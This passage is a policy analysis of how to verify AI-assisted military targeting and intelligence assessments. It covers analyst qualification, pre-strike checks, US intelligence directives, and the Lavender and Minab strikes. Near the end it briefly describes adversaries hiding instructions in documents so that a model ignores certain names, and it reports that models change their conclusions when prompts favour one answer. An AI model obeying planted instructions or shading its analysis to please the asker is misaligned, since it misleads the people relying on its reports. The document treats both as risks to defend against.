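But the pass-mark test can reveal such problems. If experienced analysts who do well with raw images keep failing on the AI's outputs, the likely cause is the display or the model, and the unit should stop using that function until somebody fixes it. Conversely, a system that passed every technical test may still be unsafe with a crew that doesn't understand it. Hawley observes that with such a crew, an automated system becomes fully automated in practice, whatever the policy on human control.

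To limit false assurance, a certificate should name the system, version and tasks the holder was tested on. A supervisor is much less likely to misread "Qualified to accept vehicle detections in satellite images, model version 4" than "AI qualified".

### Too few qualified people

Strict requirements can leave a unit unable to work. Suppose a cell needs two qualified analysts on each of three daily shifts, which takes about nine people after allowing for leave and illness. It has ten excellent analysts, who each miss only 1 percent of errors. The cell should expect five or six of them to pass the 59-error test, or seven or eight to pass the 93-error test, both fewer than the nine it needs.

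People who favour faster adoption have a strong point here. The cell will keep choosing targets even if its analysts fail the exam. It may go back to error-prone spreadsheets, or overwork the five who passed until they are too tired to notice mistakes. An unenforced requirement also weakens discipline, because people learn which rules they can ignore.

Dividing the work is usually better than lowering the standard for everyone. An analyst who has passed the 29-error test could accept detections that would lead only to another look by a drone. Only someone with the full qualification could accept a detection as part of the case for a strike. A trainee could do either job alongside a qualified analyst who reviews each item independently. The Marine who uses Maven to file a routine report needs a short lesson and perhaps the quiz.

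The rules should also include an emergency waiver, because people will otherwise improvise one. The task force commander might allow a named analyst to work without the full qualification for 72 hours, provided that a second person checks each detection before anyone nominates it for attack. If the commander signs the same waiver every three days, the unit is short of qualified analysts, and the higher headquarters that set the requirement should either send more or expect fewer targets.

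### Losing the skill being tested

An analyst who spends a year accepting and rejecting the yellow boxes that software draws on images rarely searches an image from scratch. By the time the certificate is due for renewal, the analyst may be faster with the software but worse at searching without it, which is the skill needed to find its mistakes. New recruits may never have learned that skill. A whole organisation can lose skills this way. The Army reduced training and experience for Patriot missile crews at a time when the automation seemed to be working well.

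Keeping the pass mark fixed is part of the remedy. If examiners adjust it so that the usual share of candidates pass, the standard will fall as candidates' skills decline, and the pass rate will not show it. Examiners should also report scores for work without AI separately, because a good overall score can hide a decline in them.

Regular practice is the other part. A cell could set aside two hours every fortnight for analysts to search images with the detections turned off and then compare their finds with the model's. This would also reveal objects the model had missed. Commanders will be tempted to cancel the session because that time is hard to spare during a war, so the qualification could lapse for anyone who misses three sessions in a row.

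The skills worth protecting are those people need to catch the system's errors or to carry on when it fails. An analyst needs to be able to read images and original reports, and a commander needs to be able to ask good questions when the system shows nothing. Some other old skills are not worth keeping. Few headquarters, for example, need officers who can calculate fuel loads by hand if a calculator does it reliably.

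## Verifying an AI-generated target before a strike

Under the Pentagon's 2016 target development manual, staff may validate a target only if its function is relevant to the commander's objectives and an attack on it would meet the requirements of the law of war (quoted in Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*). When a model labels a building "ammunition depot", the label is at best a good guess about the building's function. Staff still have to check whether the label is right and whether the target meets both conditions.

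### Six checks before approval

Suppose a model marks a warehouse on the edge of a town as an ammunition depot, mainly because lorries arrive there at night.

1. Is the object what the AI says it is? The analyst opens the original images and asks what else would look like this. A food wholesaler also takes deliveries at night. A depot would probably have guards or earth banks, so the analyst looks for those.
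2. Is it a lawful target now? The warehouse may have held ammunition in spring and flour since June. The law looks at the circumstances at the time of the attack. If staff doubt that a normally civilian building has a military use, they must presume that it has none.
3. How old is the evidence? Staff date each item separately. The lorries may appear in last week's images while the only picture of a guard post is two years old.
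4. Who else is there? Staff look for people who live, work or shelter nearby, and ask where those people will be at the planned hour.
5. Does the damage estimate hold? The collateral damage estimate may assume that the warehouse is empty at night. But the model picked the building because lorries arrive at night, so somebody must be driving and unloading them.
6. Would the case stand without the AI's recommendation? The targeting officer writes out the case for the attack without citing any AI output. If all that remains is one intercepted call about "the store", the case is too weak.

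Each check should leave a record that another officer can read without asking the person who made it.

| Check | Record | Do not go on if |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The original image with its time and place; who looked; what else the object could be | Nobody has opened the original |
| Lawful target now | The military function, the evidence for it and the objective that the attack serves | The function is only a past one |
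| Age of evidence | The date the sensor or source collected each item; any open warning | An item is past its age limit |
| Other people | Who looked for civilians, how and when; protected places nearby | Nobody has looked at the planned hour |
| Damage estimate | The weapon, the hour and the number of people assumed | Any assumption has changed |
| Case without the AI | Two or three sentences, with the origin of each source | No independent evidence remains |

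The checks are in this order because the later ones rely on the earlier ones. Even a careful damage estimate for a depot is useless if the building is actually a bakery. If the search for civilians finds a playground, staff have to return to the first question.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that US doctrine expects targeting officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources, and does not allow them to simply accept the target coding they inherit from a database. "Current" needs a numerical limit, though. A local rule might require an image from the past seven days for a building and from the past ten minutes for a vehicle (both figures are illustrative). The limit should apply to the date of the image, because an entry marked "reviewed in January" may be based on an image from 2019.

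### What makes evidence independent

Evidence is independent of an AI output if whatever could make the output wrong would not also make the evidence wrong. A radar image taken today is largely independent of a label that a model gave to last month's photograph, but a map layer that copies the label is not independent at all.

In an example with invented figures, an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 200, or 2 percent, are real targets. The AI finds 90 percent of the real targets and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other objects. It therefore marks 180 real targets and 490 other objects, so only about 27 percent of its 670 alerts are right. Most of the alerts are wrong, even though the AI isn't especially bad, because there are 49 times as many other objects as real targets.

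Now staff check every alert against a second source of the same quality.

| Second source | Real targets confirmed | Other objects confirmed | Share of confirmed alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Independent | 162 | About 25 | 87% |
| Repeats half of the AI's false alarms | 162 | 245 | 40% |
| Draws on the same data and repeats every alert | 180 | 490 | 27% |

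Working with odds gives the same result. The odds that an object is a real target start at 1 to 49. The AI is 18 times as likely to mark a real target as to mark something else (0.90 divided by 0.05), so an alert raises the odds to 18 to 49. An independent confirmation multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 49, or about 87 percent. A source that would have agreed with the AI regardless leaves the odds at 18 to 49.

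Requiring confirmation raises the number of real targets missed from 20 to 38 out of 200, because the second source fails to confirm 18 that the AI detected. About one confirmed alert in eight is still wrong, so a match between two sources can't replace the other checks.

An analyst can test whether two items are independent by tracing each back to the camera, person or database it came from. Independence also depends on which mistake staff are worried about. A colleague who looks at the same photograph may notice that a supposed launcher is really a lorry, but can't tell from the photograph whether the vehicle has since left.

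### What a confidence score of 0.94 means

A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to its output. If the model is well calibrated, about 94 of every 100 detections that score 0.94 are correct. Developers measure calibration on a set of test images, and the result holds only for images that resemble the test set.

A model's confidence score can be badly wrong even when the objects look exactly the same as in the test. Suppose half the vehicles in the test images were launchers, and a score of 0.94 was accurate there. The unit then uses the model in a district where only 2 percent of vehicles are launchers. Unless somebody adjusts the scores for the new district, a detection that still scores 0.94 has about a 24 percent chance of being right, by the same arithmetic as before.

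As in the earlier coalition example, the score also reflects only what the object looks like, not how old the image is or whether the launcher still works. Scores from different models may not be comparable, so a partner's 0.94 isn't necessarily stronger evidence than a home-built system's 0.88.

Instead of the score, a unit can report how often its staff confirmed recent detections with similar scores. For example, "Staff confirmed 40 of the last 160 detections that scored above 0.9 in this district" would give the commander a much better idea of what to expect.

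### Questions to ask aloud

The Cove proposes a spoken exchange for the targeting board. In a single statement, the operator gives the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for the data's provenance. The commander acknowledges each of these by name before authorising the strike. In a shorter version for urgent targets, the commander signs a checklist of the four elements.

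Stating the recommendation would reveal whether the commander and operator are looking at different targets. Stating the score would at least keep a low one from going unnoticed. The model's identifier would show whether the software had changed since the shift qualified on it, and the provenance would show whether the data came from a partner or an unknown source. The exchange would be better with a fifth element, the date of the newest image. By the fiftieth target, the operator and commander may be repeating the words without thinking about them. In an exercise, a supervisor could occasionally have the operator read out the wrong model version to see whether the commander notices.

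The journal's flag for suspect data applies when the data's provenance is unknown, when a partner supplied it, or when the model was recently updated. The flag doesn't stop an attack. It also has a large gap, because an old entry in a trusted national database would not be flagged. Drafters should add a category for data past its age limit, and a flag in that category should stop the attack until someone has checked the data.

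The Cove also suggests five questions for the legal officer to go through with the commander.

| Question, in short | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Can we tell that the target is lawful from evidence independent of the AI? | A launcher that only the model has identified | Two sources with the same hidden origin |
| Is the attack proportionate, given the damage estimate? | Expected harm that outweighs the target's value | An estimate for the wrong kind of building |
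| Where did the data come from, and which flags apply? | Partner data, a new model, unverified training data | Old data from a trusted agency |
| Do Australian rules of engagement allow this, whatever the partner's standard? | A strike that only the partner may carry out | A factual mistake about the target |
| What would you ask if you had ten more seconds? | A doubt that nobody has voiced | The doubts of people outside the room |

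The last question may be the most useful because it gives the lawyer a chance to admit what they don't know. If the lawyer answers "whether anyone has seen this building since last year", the commander shouldn't approve the strike until somebody finds out. The script doesn't include this rule, so a unit that adopts the script should add it.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known dispute about how people check AI-generated targets concerns Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza. The Cove summarises both sides.

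In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military relied on AI-derived target lists on a large scale and reviewed them less thoroughly than usual. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Personnel reportedly approved recommendations from Lavender, an AI system, after 20 seconds and treated them as equal to a human analyst's work. The disputed figures include a list of 37,000 targets and an error rate of 10 percent.

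The IDF acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied that the system was autonomous, said such tools aid human analysis and do not replace it, and called the published figures "baseless in fact".

The two accounts of verification conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF described what the system was for and the officers described how people used it. A tool meant to help analysts can still produce a list that someone approves in 20 seconds. That approval would be less alarming if another analyst had already examined the file and found separate evidence. A log of what each reviewer opened, and of any earlier check, could resolve much of the disagreement, but no such log is public.

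As The Cove argues, the military needed a clear procedure whichever figures are right, but the figures still matter. A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 wrong entries. The lower numbers the journal uses for contrast, 1 percent of 3,700, would mean 37.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

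President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days later, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings. The Pentagon had still published nothing by early December. Almost everything known about decisions inside the military therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency.

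The evidence about the building is much firmer. It stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Later images show public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Amnesty International (2026) could see people in front of the school in an image from 1 December 2025. An analyst with a three-month-old image could have found strong reasons to doubt that the building was military.

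#### How the error got through

*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer, gives the most detailed account of the preliminary military inquiry. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the school as a military target, and officers at US Central Command used that data to create the strike coordinates. Those officers are responsible for checking the agency's data, and intelligence officers are expected to update old data with newer imagery. As of March, investigators did not know why nobody had updated the data on the school.

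Later reports suggest the military had been warned. A letter from Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the building's status as early as 2019, yet staff kept revalidating it as a target. Each revalidation could have made the entry look more current without adding new evidence. According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, the analyst's note was stored in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, and the imagery was reportedly seven years old.

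Commanders may also have seen a more general warning. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets at the start of the war. If so, the database did flag outdated intelligence, but commanders could approve a target without resolving the warning.

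The search for civilians seems to have failed too. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but Allam reports that the administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Nobody can test that claim, but anyone mapping the people around this building would probably have noticed a school.

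#### What part did AI play?

In March, officials told the Times that investigators had considered AI as a possible cause of the deadly school strike in Iran, but that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists years before a war.

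Bloomberg's investigation described a larger role for the Maven Smart System. People involved in the internal review said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites for the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

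These accounts can all be true. The error seems to have begun in a database that people maintained, and no public evidence suggests that a model misread a picture of the school. Maven may then have passed the error on. Just Security raised this possibility soon after the strike, warning that software can make an old mistake look like a confident analytical judgment. It is unclear whether this changed anyone's decision, because officers working from a spreadsheet might have approved the same site.

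The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion and not a finding. Even if he was right, that wouldn't settle much. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

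Minab also exposes a weakness in the sixth check. If officers had removed Maven's recommendation and asked whether the case still stood, they would have found the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry and could have answered yes. But the recommendation came from that entry, according to Bloomberg. The check works only if staff also set aside the data behind the recommendation. Here, they would then have needed a recent image of the building.

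The same kind of mistake happened in 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA used outdated maps to supply a target in Belgrade. The strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. A rule can prevent that assumption by requiring the headquarters that receives a target to do its own check and record the date, no matter who sent the target.

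#### Was there time to check again?

The compound at Minab was probably a planned target from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, according to Albergotti's sources. Reviewers would normally check such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new images if they saw something odd. It is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison. The case for skipping a fresh look was weak because the building could not move.

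The UN mission counted two missile strikes on the school, and Just Security counted three. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact, and the second missile hit that room. Investigators still have to establish whether anyone checked the result of the first strike before the others. If the missiles were already in flight or due to arrive within seconds, there may have been no time to check. When there is time to check between strikes, the rule should treat each further weapon as a new decision and require a new check of who is there.

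The legal conclusions differ. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security agreed that a failure to verify would break the law, but considered a war crimes case unlikely unless there was intent, or evidence that commanders had been specifically warned. Its analysis came before the reports of bypassed warnings. Those reports weaken its argument but don't refute it, because the warnings apparently concerned old data in general.

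### Can AI make verification better?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. Software can compare old and new satellite images of thousands of sites and search public sources that a busy analyst would never open, such as the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school. The argument is strong because both jobs are tedious, and people had years to do them but did not.

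It is harder to show that software would have prevented the strike. An analyst had apparently spotted the problem in 2019, and the database reportedly contained warnings about old data, so another alert might also have failed to prevent it.

Central Command has since tried this approach. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source information and tightened its review of planned targets. These changes are sensible, but no public figures show how many errors they catch. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so the wrong entry remains until a person changes it.

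Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data first reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. The models have changed since then, so these figures shouldn't be used to judge the current system. Even a system that is less accurate than an analyst can be useful for checking the analyst's work if it makes different mistakes.

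In a hypothetical case, a headquarters has 1,000 planned targets, ten of which are civilian sites. A checking tool that uses newer, separate data catches 90 percent of the wrong targets and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. It flags nine of the ten mistakes and about 50 valid targets. Most of the flags are wrong, but analysts can find nine mistakes by looking closely at 59 files instead of 1,000. A false alarm from this tool takes up some of an analyst's time, but a false alarm from a tool that proposes targets can lead to an attack on civilians.

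Faster targeting could cancel out this benefit. If better checking halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but the military strikes three times as often, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half. People who expect AI to reduce civilian harm need to consider the number of mistaken strikes as well as the rate.

The rules can allow for both possibilities by letting software send a target back to an analyst but never clear one for attack. In the illustration, one of the roughly 940 unflagged targets is still a civilian site, so unflagged targets need all six checks too.

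## Verifying AI-assisted intelligence analysis

A commander can order a new photograph to check whether a warehouse holds ammunition, but can't check a forecast of a foreign cabinet's decision that way. In *AI and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on an agency to do part of their seeing and reasoning because they can't be there themselves. They usually can't check the agency's assessment either, so most of the checking has to happen before the agency releases it.

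An assessment is also a judgment with a stated uncertainty, which makes it hard to prove wrong. "The brigade will probably move south" can be a sound judgment even if the brigade stays put, because "probably" allows for that. Mistakes can take years to discover. In October 2002, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors did not establish that it had no stockpiles until after the invasion. Edmondson warns in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed can weaken analysts' judgment in ways that rarely show up as immediate errors. A verification rule therefore has to test the evidence and reasoning when the assessment is made.

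### What the US standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for US intelligence agencies in Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). The Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard traces the rules on analysis to a reform law Congress passed in 2004. Two directives matter most here. ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine tradecraft standards, and agency heads must train analysts in them every year. ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how analysts cite evidence. Neither mentions AI, but an AI-drafted product must meet the same standards as any other.

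Under ICD 206, every judgment that depends on a source needs an endnote, which should cite the most original source that is fit for use. If a model summarised 60 radio messages, the endnote should cite the messages rather than the summary. The analyst must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age, its access to the facts, its motives and the chance of deception. If the source was machine-translated, the analyst should also state whether a linguist has checked the translation.

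ICD 203 requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two fixed sets of terms, and a product that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
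| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Language models often write "could" or "is expected to", which are not terms on this scale. Software can replace them automatically, but changing "could" to "likely" means stating a probability of at least 55 percent, even if nobody made that estimate.

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgment is, so an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing on heads. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. For the same reason, nobody should copy a model's confidence score into an assessment as the analyst's confidence.

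Analysts must also consider plausible alternatives. A model asked for three may give three versions of one idea, such as a brigade moving south by road, by night or in two columns. A real alternative would be that the movement is an exercise or a deception. It helps if analysts write down at least one rival explanation before opening the AI draft.

Finally, the reader must be able to tell information from assumptions and judgments. "Twelve fuel trucks are at the depot" is information. "The trucks belong to this brigade" may be an assumption, and "the brigade is preparing to leave" is a judgment. A fluent draft can combine all three into "the brigade is fuelling for a move". A reviewer can separate them by marking each clause I, A or J in the margin.

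The right check depends on what the model did.

| The model's task | A likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | "May" becomes "will" | A linguist reads or hears the original behind each main judgment |
| Summarise | The summary omits that the speaker was repeating hearsay | Read the full report |
| Select | Messages that point the other way disappear | Read a sample of what the model left out |
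| Draft | An endnote leads to a report that doesn't contain the claim | Open every endnote behind a main judgment |

ICD 206 has two gaps that matter to military units. It covers only the types of product that agencies designate, which may not include a commander's morning briefing. It also lets agencies issue urgent products, including those for unit-level operations, without full sourcing if they reissue them with full sourcing within 30 days, by which time the operation may be over. A local rule can require original sources for the main judgment when the product is first issued and allow the other sources to be added later.

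### Rules on citing and labelling AI

ODNI's 2025 directive *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505) holds intelligence staff accountable for analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operational or security needs prevent this. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable.

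The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced". On a narrow reading, a machine translation that an analyst later rewrote needs no label, even though the translation could have dropped a "may" that would have changed the analyst's judgment. A unit could label a product whenever someone would have to reconsider one of its main judgments on learning that the AI's output was wrong.

ICD 505 also exempts free public AI tools from nearly all its requirements if staff use them unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who pastes a foreign news article into a free chatbot may therefore have no duty under this directive to give the reader a label. The directive's risk management sections cite the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced, so drafters should ask their agency's chief AI officer which of those practices still apply. The wording on labels and accountability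 doesn't depend on that memorandum.

A separate standard from December 2024, ICS 206-01, covers the citation of public and commercial information, including the output of AI tools. A trainer of open-source analysts quoted by Federal News Network said the standard applies across the intelligence community and to all-source analysis. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, and readers need details such as the model version, the prompt and the settings to judge its output. A sample citation from the software company Babel Street names the platform and quotes the prompt.

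Citing an AI model is useful, but the model works from information that others collected, such as a listening unit's report on a brigade's radio traffic. Analysts should therefore always cite the original report alongside the AI output. Their unit should also save the output, since the same prompt may produce different text later. ICD 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year, and gives a chat session transcript as one example.

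The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has gone furthest in labelling machine-made products. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency puts a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around products that no person has touched. The template includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. This is much better than a single "AI" stamp, because a machine that only distributed a product can't have misread the image. The template still doesn't show how often the machine is right, so a unit could add a line giving the share of similar products that analysts later corrected.

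No allied intelligence service appears to have published a comparable labelling rule, so a headquarters that receives allied assessments shouldn't assume that unlabelled ones were produced without AI.

### Checking one paragraph, claim by claim

Return to the analyst with 60 intercepted messages from an enemy brigade. In this illustration, the language model produces the following draft:

> The brigade has orders to move south. Forty-one intercepted messages refer to the move, and a partner service has confirmed it. Satellite images show the brigade fuelling for the journey. We assess with high confidence that the brigade will probably move south within 48 hours.

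It reads well, and every statement has an endnote. A reviewer opens them.

| Claim | What the originals contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade has orders | One officer said "we may get orders"; the translation lost "may" | Unsupported |
| 41 messages refer to the move | 40 come from a supply officer repeating a rumour | True, but only two speakers |
| A partner confirmed it | The partner's report relies on a summary of the same intercepts | No new source |
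| The brigade is fuelling for the journey | Twelve fuel trucks stand at the depot | The trucks are information, the journey is inference |
| High confidence; probably | Nothing beyond the items above | Wrong format, and too strong |

To trace a claim, the reviewer follows its endnote back to a person or a sensor. The partner's report fails at this step because its endnote leads to another summary. To test whether the original supports the claim, the reviewer should read the original first and briefly note what it establishes before comparing that with the draft. Someone who has just read "the brigade has orders" in the draft can easily misread "we may get orders" in the original as confirmation.

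Endnotes don't show what the draft left out. The model used 41 of the 60 messages, so the reviewer reads the other 19. Two of them request winter stoves for the brigade's current camp, which would be strange if the brigade were about to leave.

A reviewer can read 19 messages quickly but has to sample a larger collection. Suppose the model discarded 6,000 messages and 3 percent of them support the opposite conclusion. A random sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of those. If only one message is vital, however, the sample would almost certainly miss it. The reviewer should therefore also search for terms that would fit the opposite conclusion, such as "leave", "repairs" or "stoves".

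The next step is to count the sources by origin. The draft's evidence comes from two officers, one of whom was passing on a rumour, and one set of images, although it appears to rest on 41 messages, a partner and a satellite.

The reviewer still needs a likelihood. Older imagery shows that fuel trucks have gathered at this depot six times this year, and that the brigade moved within two days after two of those occasions. One in three falls within "unlikely". The officer's remark argues for a higher figure and the stoves for a lower one, so the reviewer stays in that band. Six cases are very few, which is a reason for low confidence. The corrected paragraph reads:

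> The brigade is unlikely to move south within 48 hours. Twelve fuel trucks are at its depot, but the brigade moved after only two of six similar gatherings this year. One officer said the brigade might receive orders to move, and another repeated a rumour that it would. Two messages request winter stoves for the current camp. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on few sources. Orders to the bridging company would make a move more likely.

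A commander may still want to guard the southern road, since "unlikely" can mean a chance of up to 45 percent. If yesterday's briefing used "probably", ICD 203 also requires the analyst to explain the change in today's briefing.

### How often the models are wrong

Published error rates for AI models are a poor guide to their reliability in intelligence analysis. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and invented answers up to 94 percent of the time when asked about things that do not exist. These figures are out of date because agencies have moved to newer models. The questions also test what a model can recall, whereas an analyst usually gives it documents to work from. Nobody appears to have published comparable 2026 rates for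 summarising, citing or forecasting from intelligence reports.

A unit can measure its own error rate. Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen claims from recent drafts and find that the cited reports don't support six of them. The observed rate is 2 percent, and the true rate is probably between 1 and 4 percent. At 2 percent, if errors are independent, a two-page assessment with 25 claims has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98²⁵). The unit should count errors in translation, summary and citation separately, because a different person may have to fix each.

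Forecasts take longer to score. Of every 100 events that analysts call "likely", between 55 and 80 should happen. If a model proposed the wording and only 40 of the 100 happen, the unit knows that the model's drafts overstate likelihood. With only 10 or 20 forecasts, luck could easily explain the difference.

Better access to information doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (*Generative AI for Analysts*, 2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. The analysts' reports drew on 40 percent more sources, covered 34 percent more topics and used more advanced methods. Yet their forecast errors rose by 59 percent, apparently because they struggled to combine a more balanced mix of information, especially when they were already overloaded. Financial forecasting differs from intelligence analysis, and the tools have changed since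 then, but the result is still a reason not to judge an assessment by the number of sources it cites.

An agency could run a fairer test by randomly assigning its own staff to work with or without an AI tool, as Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) did with 30 participants in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*. It would need many more people to measure rare mistakes.

### One report that comes back as three

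The partner's "confirmation" in the example is what analysts call circular reporting, an old problem that AI makes faster and harder to see. On Monday, a listening unit reports a rumour of a move, and a model includes it in a daily digest. On Tuesday, a partner's model reads the digest and writes that "sources indicate" a move. On Wednesday, the first agency's model finds the original report, the digest and the partner's product, and cites all three. Because each model has reworded the rumour, a search for copied sentences finds nothing.

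ICD 206 deals with only part of this. It directs analysts to the most original source, but a partner's report may be the most original one they are allowed to open. A summary statement explaining which sources really corroborate one another is "strongly encouraged", so analysts can leave it out and still comply.

A stricter rule would give each original report a number that stays attached to every summary, translation and draft derived from it. Analysts would then count distinct numbers instead of documents. Partners who can't reveal a source could still say whether their report depends on a particular numbered report. Until they answer, analysts should not raise the confidence level on the basis of the partner's report. The drawback is that analysts will sometimes undervalue a second source that really is independent.

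Two models that read the same 60 messages also count as one source. Their agreement suggests that neither misread the text, but not that the supply officer's rumour was true.

### Planted and synthetic material

Both directives list deception as something that can affect a source's quality. But they place that warning in the description of a source, which assumes that an analyst has read the source and wondered who produced it. A model may process 5,000 web pages before anyone looks at one. An adversary can exploit this by publishing the same false story on 50 sites, or by hiding instructions in a document that tell a model to ignore certain names.

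Training people to spot fakes helps to some extent. In 2024, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which intelligence analysts employed by the US government judged real and AI-generated images. A brief training session made the analysts better at telling the two apart. Earlier research had found that such training helped people detect fakes but not recognise real images. Recognising real images matters just as much, because an analyst who suspects everything will throw away good evidence. The visible flaws that people learn to look for may disappear as generators improve.

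Analysts should check the origin of any item that supports a main judgment by recording who first published or collected it, who could have altered it since, and who would gain if the agency believed it. They should then look for evidence that an adversary would find hard to control. An enemy can easily fake a radio message about a unit leaving its camp, but it is much harder to also fake the tyre tracks and empty camp in a commercial satellite image.

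Outside documents should also go through a model that cannot send messages or change files, so that an instruction hidden in them can at worst spoil a summary. The reviewer must still be able to open the original.

### Using AI to check analysts

It would be unfair to compare AI with a perfect analyst, because people made the mistaken judgments on Iraq without language models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe argues that waiting for a risk-free approach would mean waiting forever (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns that agencies that do not change may become obsolete. Timeliness is also one of ICD 203's standards, and even a perfect assessment does not meet that standard if it arrives after the decision.

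Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA plans to use AI tools to help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. The agency had already produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. A reviewing tool could flag a judgment without an endnote, a sentence that combines a likelihood with a confidence level, or an unexplained change from an earlier conclusion. It could check every draft at any hour, regardless of the author's seniority.

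Some evidence comes from the neighbouring field of cybersecurity. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes a checklist based on interviews with experienced staff in security operations centres, which watch computer networks for attacks. Language models used the checklist to score analysts' reports and gave comments the analysts could act on. A more ambitious proposal in The Cipher Brief would have AI tools record each step of an analysis, including the hypotheses analysts considered and rejected. Such a log would have helped the reviewer of the brigade paragraph, but it would be much less useful if a model made up the rejected hypotheses afterwards to complete the record.

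A draft can follow every formatting rule and still be wrong. A formatting check would not have revealed that the partner's report relied on the same intercepts. It is also unclear how well models meet analytic tradecraft standards. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists this as a research question from an Air Force intelligence staff.

A prompt that favors one conclusion can also change a model's answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on artificial data with known correct answers. The models that were most accurate when the question was neutral were often the most likely to change their conclusion when the prompt favored one. An agency that buys the most accurate model to review its analysis may therefore get one that agrees with whoever is asking.

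A unit can test whether hints in the prompt change a model's answer by giving it the same evidence three times: once neutrally, once with a hint that an enemy brigade will move, and once with a hint that it will stay. If the answer follows the hints, the reviewer should disregard it. An AI tool used to check a draft should run on a different model from the one that wrote it, because a model may repeat its own misreading.

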